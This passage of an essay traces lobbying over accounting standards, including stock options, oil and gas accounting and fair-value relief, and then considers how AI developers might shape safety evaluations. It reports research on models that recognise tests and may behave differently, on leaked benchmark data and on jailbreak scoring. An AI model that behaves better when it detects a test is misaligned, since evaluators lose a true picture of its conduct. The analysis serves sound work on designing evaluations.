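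The objection that nobody could value the options reliably is stronger. Black-Scholes is a formula for options that people can trade, but employees can't sell theirs and lose them if they leave too early. To deal with this, the Board had companies value the options over the time they expected employees to hold them, which is usually shorter than the full term, and record no expense for options that employees lost before earning them. If the staff in the example exercise after three years on average, the value of each option falls from 21.4 to 16.4 dollars.

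That still leaves room for judgement, which managers can use. In the Board's illustration, a six-year option on a 50-dollar share is worth 17.15 dollars if the company pays dividends of 2.5%, and 22.80 if it pays none. Under the standard, companies with several equally good estimates of volatility were to use the low end of the range. Bradley also complained that companies without publicly traded shares could ignore volatility. On the example grant, such a company would report 11.1 million dollars and a listed one 21.4 million, although the standard was meant to make accounts comparable.

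But these problems are reasons to tighten the assumptions. They don't make zero a good estimate, because every plausible set of assumptions for the example gives a figure well above it. Accounts include many other rough estimates, such as how many loans will go bad or what retired employees' health care will cost. Some companies that called the option models too inaccurate for their accounts were already using them to decide how many options to grant.

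Finally, opponents argued that the rule would harm young firms. Bradley cited a survey estimating that high-technology companies would lose almost 50% of their reported earnings and other companies about 6%. Young technology firms grant more options and have more volatile shares, both of which would increase the expense they had to report. Washington Technology's *'Encourage,' Not Mandate Option Charge, Says FASB* quotes the president of one small firm that had borrowed from banks. He said that the firm had to explain anything affecting the bottom line to its banks, and that the rule would have made life "a lot tougher".

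His worry was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the opponents' own proposal to put the information in a footnote. If lenders and investors read footnotes carefully, they would learn nothing new when the figure moved into the profit calculation, and the change shouldn't frighten them. If they don't, the old rule was helping young firms raise money cheaply by leaving people too optimistic about them. Changing the rule would then do those firms real harm, but it would do so by correcting that mistake.

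A legislature may still think that young firms deserve help. In his January 1994 letter, Levitt quoted several people on why accounting is a bad way to provide it. One of them, former FASB chairman Donald Kirk, had said that decision-makers may choose to ignore a measurement for political reasons. If the measurer builds the politics into the measurement, the measurer takes the blame for an unsound decision and loses credibility. Congress could instead have given start-ups a tax break that everyone could see and whose cost they could debate.

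On the merits, then, the Board had the better argument on whether options were a cost, and its case on how to measure them was weaker but adequate. Bradley could point out in reply that major groups representing shareholders, whom the accounts are supposed to serve, opposed the 1993 draft and preferred a footnote. Those groups may have misjudged their members' interests, but the dispute was not simply between companies and investors.

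### Informing, threatening and capture

The opponents of the 1993 draft both corrected the Board and threatened it. Lobbying informs standard setters when it changes a standard by changing what they believe. The draft would have required companies to record an asset, "prepaid compensation", on the day they granted options, as if they had paid in advance for work. Many respondents pointed out that the Board's own definition of an asset required control, and that companies did not control future work because employees were free to leave. The Board agreed and dropped the idea. The respondents may have had selfish motives, but they were right, and the standard improved.

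A threat can make standard setters change a standard without changing their minds. In the 1995 standard, FASB stated that it still thought companies should charge the cost of options against profit. It had chosen disclosure in footnotes instead "to bring closure to the divisive debate", which it said threatened the future of private standard setting. Standard setters seldom document a threat so openly. Gramm's promise of legislation was an explicit threat. Levitt apparently believed he was protecting the Board, but his advice worked in much the same way because it warned the Board of the danger from Congress. Nobody had to carry out the threat, and the bills to overrule the Board failed.

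People can inform and threaten at the same time. Bradley made a serious argument about costs and benefits and also reminded the Board that Congress was watching. The Board could learn from the 88 to 9 vote how strongly elected representatives felt, but not what an option was worth.

A standards body is captured when it regularly serves the parties its standards affect at the expense of those it should protect, so one defeat under threat doesn't show that the board was captured. A captured board would hardly have published the 1993 draft, explained in the final standard why its own compromise was second best, or returned to the subject in 2003. For ten years, however, investors got much the same accounts as a captured board would have given them.

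Industry also attempted something closer to capture. An opinion column in Accounting Today, *FASB Finally Finds Freedom at 40*, recalls that most of the Board's money came from corporate contributions, a dependence that Congress ended after Enron by imposing a levy on listed companies. According to the column, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also tried behind the scenes to fill most of the seats among the trustees who appoint the Board with people from companies that prepare accounts. Those trustees could then have quietly chosen members who already shared industry's view, and companies would not have needed to threaten the Board with rallies and Senate votes.

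### What comment letters do

Most lobbying is done by letter, and the options project attracted a great many letters. FASB published the letter counts up to 1995, and PLANSPONSOR's *FASB Holds Firm to Option Expensing Stance* reported the 2004 count.

| Stage | Letters | What the Board did next |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to comment, 1984 | 144 | Went on with the project |
| Tentative decisions, 1985–88 | More than 200 | Kept its view, but set the project aside |
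| Tentative decisions, 1992–93 | More than 450 | Published a draft requiring the charge |
| Draft of June 1993 | 1,786, about 1,000 of them form letters | Dropped the requirement |
| Draft of March 2004 | 13,775 by August | Required the charge |

Wrege and colleagues give a lower figure for the 2004 comment period, 6,534 letters, and write that most of them opposed the charge. On either count the Board received several times as many letters as in 1993, but this time it didn't retreat, so the number of letters evidently didn't decide the outcome. The SEC's support, the divisions in Congress and the hundreds of companies that had already switched explain the outcome better. Those companies had a reason to oppose the House bill, because it might have forbidden the method they were using.

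Form letters carry little information about accounting. During the second fight, the Board said few correspondents had addressed the specific parts of its plan and most had expressed general support or opposition, according to PLANSPONSOR. But the letters about prepaid compensation changed the text, because they identified an error the Board could check against its own definitions.

A single case can't establish how much influence companies' letters usually have, and the effect is hard to measure even with many cases. A board that changes a draft after receiving critical letters may have noticed the flaw anyway. If it changes nothing, it may have already softened the draft because it expected the criticism. Companies also choose when to write, and may save the effort for standards they think they can change. A researcher who counts how often the final text matches the letters will therefore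 overestimate or underestimate their effect.

It is easier to study why people write what they do in letters to standards bodies. Abigail Allen, Karthik Ramanna and Sugata Roychowdhury examined the largest auditing firms' letters on nearly every standard that the FASB issued from 1973 to 2006, looking at how often the firms complained that a proposal would make accounts less reliable, meaning harder to verify. *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises the results.

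The auditors complained more when they faced more lawsuits and when the SEC enforced its rules more strictly. They also complained more as mergers and failures reduced the number of large firms from eight to four, perhaps because each remaining firm was a more visible target. The study found no evidence that the auditors were arguing on behalf of clients who wanted flexible rules. The auditors complained less about proposals that used fair value, which the Board increasingly favoured from the 1990s. Allen and her colleagues suggest that the firms went along with the Board's agenda where it did them little harm, to get concessions elsewhere.

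The study explains what the auditors asked for but does not test whether they got it. It offers a plausible explanation for the six firms' joint letter on options. Most of the larger firms had wanted the 1972 rule reconsidered in the early 1980s, yet in 1993 the six largest preferred a footnote. Otherwise they would have had to sign off on volatility estimates that a court might later find fault with, whereas an intrinsic value of zero is easy to defend. An auditor worried about lawsuits has reason to prefer a figure that anyone can verify, even if it is less informative than an estimate.

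## Standards that were withdrawn, suspended or overridden

The FASB's retreat on stock options is one example of a standard failing after the work on it has begun. Standards can fail at this point in several ways:

- Deadlock: the committee can't agree and abandons the project.
- Withdrawal: the body finishes a text and takes it back under pressure.
- Weakening: the body publishes a standard that demands less than it intended. This is what happened with stock options in 1995. Banks also forced the FASB to dilute a 1993 standard on valuing marketable securities, according to Zeff.
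- Suspension: the body leaves the standard on the books but stops requiring anyone to follow it.
- Override: a legislature or regulator replaces the body's decision with its own.

Standards bodies also retire obsolete documents as routine upkeep. For instance, the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 113* removed or revised old staff guidance on oil and gas accounts, mainly because the SEC had since made newer rules. Official records can also list a project that ended in bitter deadlock as "withdrawn", so anyone counting failures has to find out why each document was withdrawn.

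### The investment credit, 1962 to 1971

In 1962 Congress passed a Kennedy administration measure that gave companies a tax credit for buying new equipment. For most property the credit was 7%, so a company that spent $1 million on a machine paid $70,000 less tax. Accountants disagreed about when the company should report this gain. Under the flow-through method, its profit rises by the full $70,000 in the first year. Under the deferral method, the company treats the credit as a discount on the machine and spreads it over the machine's life, so if the machine lasts ten years, profit rises by $7,000 a year.

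The Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's part-time predecessor, acted quickly. The tax law took effect on 16 October, and according to Barr (1963), then the SEC's chief accountant, the Board had a draft out for comment by 1 November. In December it required deferral. The standard was prompt and demanding, as a counterexample to the pessimistic argument has to be, but it lasted only about a month.

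Companies stood to lose the immediate boost to their profits from the investment credit, and government officials feared that the credit would then encourage less investment. The auditors who had to apply the standard were divided. The SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco* recounts that Board members from four of the eight largest audit firms dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the standard. In January 1963 the SEC said it would accept either method, and the Board gave in the following year. Board member Leonard Spacek complained that neither the Board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors.

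The Board tried again in 1967 and 1971. Congress ended these attempts with a law that let companies choose how to account for the credit in reports that federal agencies regulate. Its Joint Committee on Taxation explained that reported profits could affect the economic recovery and that Congress wanted the credit to stimulate the economy as much as possible. The Committee also argued on accounting grounds that if the credit is a selective tax cut and not a discount on a machine, it is hard to see why a company should have to spread the gain over ten years.

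That is a reasonable argument for flow-through, but Congress let each company choose its method, provided the company disclosed it and kept to it. Two companies with identical machines and tax bills could therefore report different profits.

### Oil and gas accounting, 1977 to 1979

In 1975 Congress wanted reliable data on American energy and told the SEC to make sure that oil and gas producers followed settled accounting practices, which the SEC could rely on the FASB to develop. Producers were split about evenly between two methods of accounting for wells that found nothing. Under "successful efforts", a company charges the cost of a dry hole against profit immediately. Under "full cost", it treats dry holes as part of the price of finding oil and spreads the cost over later years.

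In December 1977 the FASB required oil and gas companies to use the successful efforts method of accounting. Small producers, who used the full cost method, led the opposition. They expected their profits to fall and to vary more from year to year, which would make it harder to raise money and discourage exploration. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas*, they enlisted Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission.

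The Department of Justice (1978) made a more careful argument, based on the SEC's legal duty to consider how its rules affected competition and to choose the least harmful option that served its purpose. The department accepted that if one method clearly gave investors a truer picture, their acting on it would not harm competition. But it doubted that successful efforts accounting was clearly better.

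A dissenting member of the FASB had also objected that the order of drilling would change the accounts. Suppose a company drills ten holes in a field, at a million dollars each, and one of them finds oil. If the first hole finds it, the other nine count as development of a known field, and the company charges no dry holes against profit. If the last hole finds it, the company charges nine million dollars against profit, even though the costs, the risks and the amount of oil are the same.

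In August 1978 the SEC overruled the FASB and allowed either method. It said it would prefer a third method, based on current values, but never required it in place of the other two. The FASB suspended its standard in February 1979, before any company had to publish a full year's accounts under it. As of 2003, the 1978 decision was the only time the SEC had formally overridden the FASB, according to CFO magazine. The SEC agreed in 1982 to detailed disclosures that the FASB had developed, but companies may still use either method. Zeff records that the SEC's chief accountant tried in 1986 to move all producers to the successful efforts method but failed.

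The critics had found a real flaw in the FASB's method, but the SEC's decision didn't fix it. Companies that use successful efforts can still get the odd result, and investors have to compare them with companies that measure profit differently. The oil and gas and investment credit disputes both ended with companies allowed to choose their method. That compromise is tempting for a regulator, but it would work badly for AI evaluation because each developer would choose the test that made its own model look better.

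### The audit regulator's metrics, 2008 to 2025

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, but its rules need the SEC's approval. In November 2024 it adopted two sets of rules to help investors judge audit firms. According to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing*, one required figures on partners' and managers' involvement in audits, their workloads, and staff training and retention. The other covered the firms' fees, finances and governance.

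Auditors strongly opposed the rules. The accountants' professional institute warned that they could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). Firms with overworked staff also had reason to oppose figures that could reveal the overwork, though they would be unlikely to say so in a comment letter.

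Timing helped the opponents at least as much as their arguments did. When the PCAOB voted, Donald Trump had already won the presidential election, and the SEC would soon have new leadership. In January the SEC extended the comment periods and postponed its decisions until March. The PCAOB withdrew both sets of rules on 11 February 2025, and the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) gives no reason for the withdrawal.

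Ho (2025) reports in *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* that the PCAOB consulted the SEC before withdrawing the rules and wanted to work towards versions that the new leadership could approve. The PCAOB kept both projects on its agenda, but Daniel Goelzer, one of its founding members, thought they were "almost certainly dead". The SEC's commissioners never voted on the rules.

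It is hard to tell how much of this was due to lobbying, because an SEC bent on deregulation might have rejected the rules even if no auditor had objected. Some of the objections also had merit. Dennis Beresford, who chaired the FASB during the first fight over stock options, said the firms had raised issues that needed more work. The one PCAOB member who voted against the rules complained that the others had rushed them through during a change of government.

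But the rush came after a long delay. An advisory committee to the US Treasury had recommended the project in October 2008, and the PCAOB didn't propose these rules until April 2024. If it had finished them even a year earlier, a friendlier SEC would have decided on them. The longer a standard takes, the more likely it is that an election will remove its supporters from power before it takes effect.

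### The ultra-wideband deadlock, 2002 to 2006

No outside authority had to overrule the committee writing a standard for ultra-wideband, a radio technology that sends data in very short pulses across a wide range of frequencies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also sets the Wi-Fi standard, approved the work in December 2002 as project 802.15.3a. The committee aimed to specify a cheap, low-power radio link fast enough to carry high-definition video over short distances.

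Companies divided into two camps, each with its own design. Intel led the WiMedia Alliance, and Freescale Semiconductor backed the UWB Forum. RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006) reports that a proposal needed 75% of the votes and that neither design ever received that share. A camp with slightly more than a quarter of the votes could therefore block the other indefinitely.

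Bob Heile, who chaired the IEEE working group that oversaw the project, wrote in an email to the IEEE's staff, *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* (2006), that the process was "in total deadlock". One alliance was willing to go ahead with a joint proposal, but the other, which he didn't name, was unwilling and had enough votes to block it.

Microwave Journal's *UWB Standardization Collapses* (2006) attributes the quarrel largely to intellectual property. The losing camp would probably have had to redesign its chips and might have had to pay for the winner's patents. According to the journal, neither camp would compromise, even when a third company offered a solution that supported both designs. The group had probably not reached consensus on anything for at least two years when it voted to disband, by a 94.7% majority, on 19 January 2006.

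Both camps could sell products without an IEEE standard and let buyers choose between them, so they had an alternative to giving in, unlike the firms in the war-of-attrition model. But consumer products were still scarce in 2010. CommLawBlog's *FCC Wraps Up Ultra-Long Ultra-Wideband Proceeding* (2010) attributes this to fighting among manufacturers, not to the technology. The deadlock may not be the whole explanation, since Heile had also mentioned significant regulatory hurdles.

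The rules didn't make deadlock inevitable. The same IEEE working group was developing another ultra-wideband standard, for low data rates, starting from a baseline of two optional designs. Members approved the draft by 158 votes to 19, and the IEEE published its approval in March 2007.

Letting the market choose between competing standards is also riskier for AI evaluation than for radios. Buyers notice when two wireless devices don't connect, and can return them. A hospital that buys an AI system can't easily tell that the developer chose the more lenient of two safety tests.

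### Fair-value accounting, October 2008 and April 2009

Lobbying can also make standard setters act very quickly. Under fair-value accounting, often called marking to market, a bank reports certain assets at their current market price. If it bought bonds for 100 million euros and their price falls to 70 million, it may have to report a 30 million euro loss even if it does not plan to sell them. Many such prices collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis.

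The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting standards that large European banks use. EU leaders complained that European banks were at a disadvantage because American rules let banks move some assets out of the fair-value category in rare circumstances. On 7 October 2008, EU finance ministers called for equal treatment, according to a European Commission statement that Mondo Visione (2008) reproduced. The Accountant reported that the EU might have made its own exceptions to the standard if the IASB had been too slow.

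The IASB suspended its normal procedure and issued the amendment to IAS 39 on 13 October, backdated to 1 July. It published no draft for comment, and the whole process took about a week, according to a summary by the audit firm KPMG in The Philippine Star, *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008). Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that eleven of twelve European banks used the amendment and so avoided 13.5 billion euros of losses.

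American banks wanted relief too. Financial firms had reported losses or write-downs of about $175 billion in 2008, according to a report reprinted in Dollars & Sense's *Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule*. On 5 March 2009 two members of Congress introduced a bill to put the FASB under the supervision of several more agencies, including bank regulators.

A week later Paul Kanjorski, a Democratic congressman, chaired a hearing on the subject. Kanjorski (2009) said in *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski* that he had previously wanted Congress to leave specific accounting rules to the experts, but he now warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not. Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, testified that dampening economic swings was not the job of accounting standard setters, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009).

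Earlier that day Herz had promised new guidance by the end of June. By the end of the hearing he had agreed to try to issue it within three weeks, to keep Congress from legislating, according to Accounting Today's *Congress Pressures FASB to Revise Mark-to-Market*. The FASB published a proposal on 16 March and approved the changes on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing.

The banks' argument had some merit, because when hardly anyone is buying, the latest price may be a poor guide to what an asset will eventually pay. The SEC's study had also recommended improvements, according to the *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*. But *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value* reports that investors and auditors worried that politicians were dictating the standards. They also had little time to find mistakes, because the vote came 17 days after the proposal.

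Two standards bodies with overlapping markets can push each other towards leniency, even if neither wants to go first, because each change becomes an argument for another. In October European ministers demanded that their banks get the same treatment as American banks, and they raised the same concern after the FASB's changes in April. The Accountant reported fears that Europe would go its own way if the IASB insisted on its usual procedure. The Accountant's *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification* reports that the IASB then split up its review of the standard and brought forward a draft of one part from October to July.

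Lobbying doesn't always delay standards, so the pessimistic argument needs correcting. Boards moved quickly here because the banks and the politicians wanted the same thing and could threaten the boards' authority, while investors who disagreed couldn't make a comparable threat. AI developers might similarly press for a quick standard if they thought a lenient one would prevent a stricter law, so a committee's speed is poor evidence that it has resisted pressure.

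### How often does lobbying succeed?

Zeff's *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (2025) collects 35 instances of political lobbying since the 1940s, from the United States, the United Kingdom and the IASB and its predecessor. Zeff defines political lobbying as action to pressure a standard setter not to issue a proposed standard, usually with explicit or implied threats. It comes mostly from companies that prepare accounts, trade associations and governments. The definition is much narrower than lobbying in general because it excludes ordinary comment letters. Read literally, it also excludes pressure to issue a standard quickly, as in October 2008.

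Zeff finds that the lobbying typically grew out of claims about a standard's economic consequences. That fits the disputes over the investment credit, oil exploration and bank losses, where much of the opposition focused on how the figures would affect the economy. He also finds that American opponents have increasingly turned to members of Congress in recent decades. Some companies went further and tried to gain control of the standard setter.

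A collection like this can show how political lobbying works, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose companies pressured standard setters over 300 proposals, 35 of which became public fights, and the companies won 20 of those. Their success rate would be about 7% (20 of 300) if the standard setters stood firm on the other 265 proposals, but 95% (285 of 300) if they quietly gave way on all of them. A historian could find the same 35 fights in the archives in both cases.

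Companies also choose which disputes to take to politicians. *Accounting standard setting* points out that doing so has drawbacks, because companies generally prefer to keep rule-making in private hands and going to politicians may make them look as if they are avoiding transparency. They are likely to do it only when the stakes are high, and perhaps when they expect to win or have already lost by ordinary means. These choices could bias the success rate in either direction.

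The historical record also depends on which events the historian chooses. In his earlier history of American standard setting, Zeff called his selection "a personal one" and said that other researchers would choose differently. He included victories for the FASB, such as a 1997 standard on derivatives that it approved although banks had appealed to Congress. But histories are more likely to include famous victories and defeats than proposals dropped after private lobbying.

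*Lobbying for Accounting Legislation* (Lee, 2025) avoids part of this problem by starting from bills in Congress that aimed to change accounting rules. Congress records every bill, including forgotten ones, so a researcher can at least count the attempts. These bills attracted over a billion dollars in lobbying between 1999 and 2022.

But a bill can influence a standards body without becoming law. Lawmakers got their changes to fair-value accounting four weeks after introducing the bill to widen supervision of the FASB, without having to pass it. During the first fight over stock options, Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill that would have effectively put the FASB out of business. Beresford told CFO that this bill worried him more than the Senate's resolution. Neither bill became law, so a count of enacted laws would record both as failures for the lobbyists.

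## What AI developers stand to gain or lose from the choice of evaluation method

Setting one parameter, volatility, to zero would have almost halved the reported cost of an ordinary stock option grant. An AI evaluation has many more such parameters, and developers don't always want them set the same way. A developer that advertises its model's programming skills wants a high score, so it has reason to favour many attempts and good tools. If a regulator asks whether the same model can break into computer networks, the developer wants a low score and has reason to favour one attempt and no tools.

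Watts and Zimmerman's explanation for accounting lobbying, that reported figures affect real money, also applies easily to AI evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) describes how customers, investors and regulators all act partly on published scores. The table lists the main choices for a developer that expects a test to make its model look dangerous or poorly protected.

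| Choice | How it can change the result | Who pays for the stricter option | What the developer would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | More attempts catch rare successes | Whoever runs the test | One attempt |
| Tools and effort | A well-equipped model solves harder tasks | Whoever runs the test | A basic set-up |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals and filters can hide an ability | The developer, which must supply an unprotected version | Safeguards on |
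| Public or secret tasks | Developers can prepare a model for public tasks | Whoever writes new tasks when old ones leak | Public tasks |
| Pass level | The same score can pass or fail | Developers whose models fail | A lenient level, or none |
| Who tests | An outsider has less reason to want a good result | The developer or taxpayers | Its own staff |
| Depth of access | A model's internals can reveal what its answers don't | The developer, in staff time and security risk | Access to the public product only |
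| Time before release | Testers with more time find more problems | The developer, in delayed sales | A few days |
| What to publish | Selective publication flatters the model | The developer, in embarrassment and lost secrets | A summary it writes itself |

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which solves a task in one attempt out of twenty, is working on a hacking task. Its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − 0.95ᵏ, rises from 5% with one attempt to about 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Under a standard that sets the threshold for "dangerous" at 50%, the model is rated safe if the test allows thirteen attempts or fewer and dangerous if it allows more.

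The pass threshold can cancel out the effect of the number of attempts. With the threshold at 95%, the model passes even if testers give it fifty attempts. A developer that loses the argument over attempts can therefore argue for a favorable threshold instead, so a committee has to settle the two together.

How a test should score repeated attempts depends on how people will use the model. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a bank that lets a model handle payments needs it to work every time. *Bank-World* (2026) ran models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. Google's Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, and Anthropic's Opus completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, and Gemini completed none that consistently. Each company could therefore propose a sensible scoring rule that ranks its own model first.

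Developers can also raise fair objections to the simple formula. If the 5% is an average over 100 tasks, and the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95, fifty attempts at each task still give a success rate of 5%. Testers therefore have to count successes task by task. Even for a single task, they can only estimate the true rate, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that putting a measured rate into the formula gives a biased answer. If 5 of 100 attempts succeeded, the formula gives 92% for fifty attempts, while the paper's recommended unbiased estimator gives 97%.

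A tester who picks the number of attempts after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends choosing several attempt counts in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

### Tools and computing budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested models on seven difficult benchmarks with much larger computing budgets than usual. Developers usually measure these budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

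The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems and varied a lot between models. For a standard, it matters more that the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. If this continues, a fixed budget will understate the abilities of each new generation of models by more than the last. A danger test with a fixed budget would then become more lenient over time, even if no one lobbied for it.

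A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Opus scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points higher when those runs counted as wrong answers. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

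Thorough testing costs more, but a large AI developer can easily afford it. If tokens cost 5 dollars per million, a test with 100 tasks, one attempt at each and a million tokens per attempt costs 500 dollars. With 50 attempts at each task and 10 million tokens per attempt, it costs 250,000 dollars, which a university group probably could not afford.

An obvious benchmark for testing effort is the effort an attacker would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on this. It gave one policy 75% for linking its testing effort to attackers' resources and listing techniques, but called for more detail on how much computing power the developer assumed attackers would have. That assumption gives a developer considerable discretion over how strong the test is, because a test based on a lone amateur's resources is much weaker than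 one based on a foreign intelligence service's.

Giving a model more help doesn't always make a test more realistic. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen's team let models submit answers repeatedly. This added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. A developer could reasonably object to the higher score, because someone with a hard medical question has nobody to tell them when the model gets it right. The objection is weaker for hacking, since intruders usually know whether they have got in.

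### Scoring the answers

A person, or more often another AI model, has to judge each answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined tests of whether people can get round a model's safeguards, trying eight methods on three small models with 50 harmful requests. The simplest scoring rule counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure of the safeguards. Under this rule, one method succeeded 96.0% of the time. When a model instead judged whether the replies were specific and convincing, the figure was 2.7%. Many of the replies merely restated the request, so they contained no refusal.

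In this case the lower figure was probably closer to the truth, so a developer that lobbied for it out of self-interest would have been right. But careful scoring may not show that a developer's model is safe. When Nguyen and colleagues sent one model each request 100 times in its original wording, even the more demanding judge found at least one harmful reply to half of the requests, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

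The form of the question can matter just as much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras put the same questions to five models with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the models scored 19.6 points higher on avoiding flattery and 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. The two versions also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect the whole procedure and not only the wording. Neither format consistently gives higher scores, so a developer has to know its own model's results before it knows which format to lobby for.

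### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that block certain questions and answers. If testers leave these safeguards on, a model that can break into networks may score zero because it refuses to try. That result is closer to what an ordinary customer can do with the model. Testing with the safeguards off measures the underlying ability, which is closer to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

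Developers disagree about which evaluation method to use. Closed developers, which keep their models on their own servers, can run a filter on every conversation, but when a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing. A standard that gave full credit for filters would therefore favour closed developers. A standard that tested every model with all its safeguards removed would treat both kinds of developer alike, but would ignore protection that closed developers provide.

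The comparison is also easy to muddle. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, by comparing the developer's own filtered service with the published weights running unfiltered on another company's servers. But the model's reasoning mode was on in the filtered version and off in the unfiltered one, so a difference in the results could come from either the filtering or the reasoning mode.

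### Leaked tasks

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how much a model gains from seeing the test questions in training. A small model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A copy trained on roughly as many examples, with the benchmark questions mixed in, averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average to 61.2%, so including the benchmark questions produced more than half of that improvement with about 1% of the data.

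Leaks also affect released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models by giving them questions from 20 benchmarks and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers, and reproduced 96% of one programming benchmark. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only about 1.5 and 1.3 points.

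Marking every leaked item as wrong is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of them without the leak. Its true average lies between the two figures, and it would still rank first if that average were near the higher one. The leak makes the model's score hard to interpret, but doesn't show that the model is worse than the others.

Developers that keep test data out of their training have a commercial reason to want secret tasks, since leaks inflate their rivals' scores. But secrecy isn't always necessary. *GIM* (2026) compared the scores of 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a benchmark and found a correlation of about 0.97, with no sign that any model had gained from seeing the public half. Secret tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check the test, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) raises among other problems.

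Keeping the tasks secret might also fail to make scores more useful to customers. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which seems right because the result depends on their assumptions about what customers want.

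### Models that recognise a test

Even if the tasks are secret, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models.

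A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognition and behaviour, although it studied the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model. If the link is weak in general, many evaluations are still usable, but a tester can't assume that it is weak for the next model.

How much access testers need depends partly on whether a model's replies show that it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports signals inside six open-weight models that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of test awareness, so someone reading only the replies would have missed most of what was detected internally. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to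 assess one leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

Outsiders can examine a closed model's internals only if its developer gives them access. A standard that requires this examination takes up closed developers' staff time and exposes their trade secrets. It burdens open-weight developers very little, because outsiders already have the weights.

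### Outside testers and the time they get

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers give testers more access, they usually do it under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the testers publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

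Testing time may cost a developer more than any other part of an evaluation. If a new model would bring in 50 million dollars a week, three extra weeks of testing would delay 150 million dollars in sales, compared with the 250,000 dollars spent on fifty attempts. A developer could accept every other strict requirement and still get a weak test by handing over the model a few days before release. It could also have a good argument for a short test, since a rival that skipped testing would take its customers in the meantime.

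After release, university researchers can test the public product at their own pace, but they often use weaker models than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined about 12,200 papers and found that the median one used models more than ten points behind the best available on an index of AI capability. Results from tests before release can go out of date because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

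### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also follow a method exactly, run it many times and publish the best result. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions of a model and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will average about 20 points above the true level.

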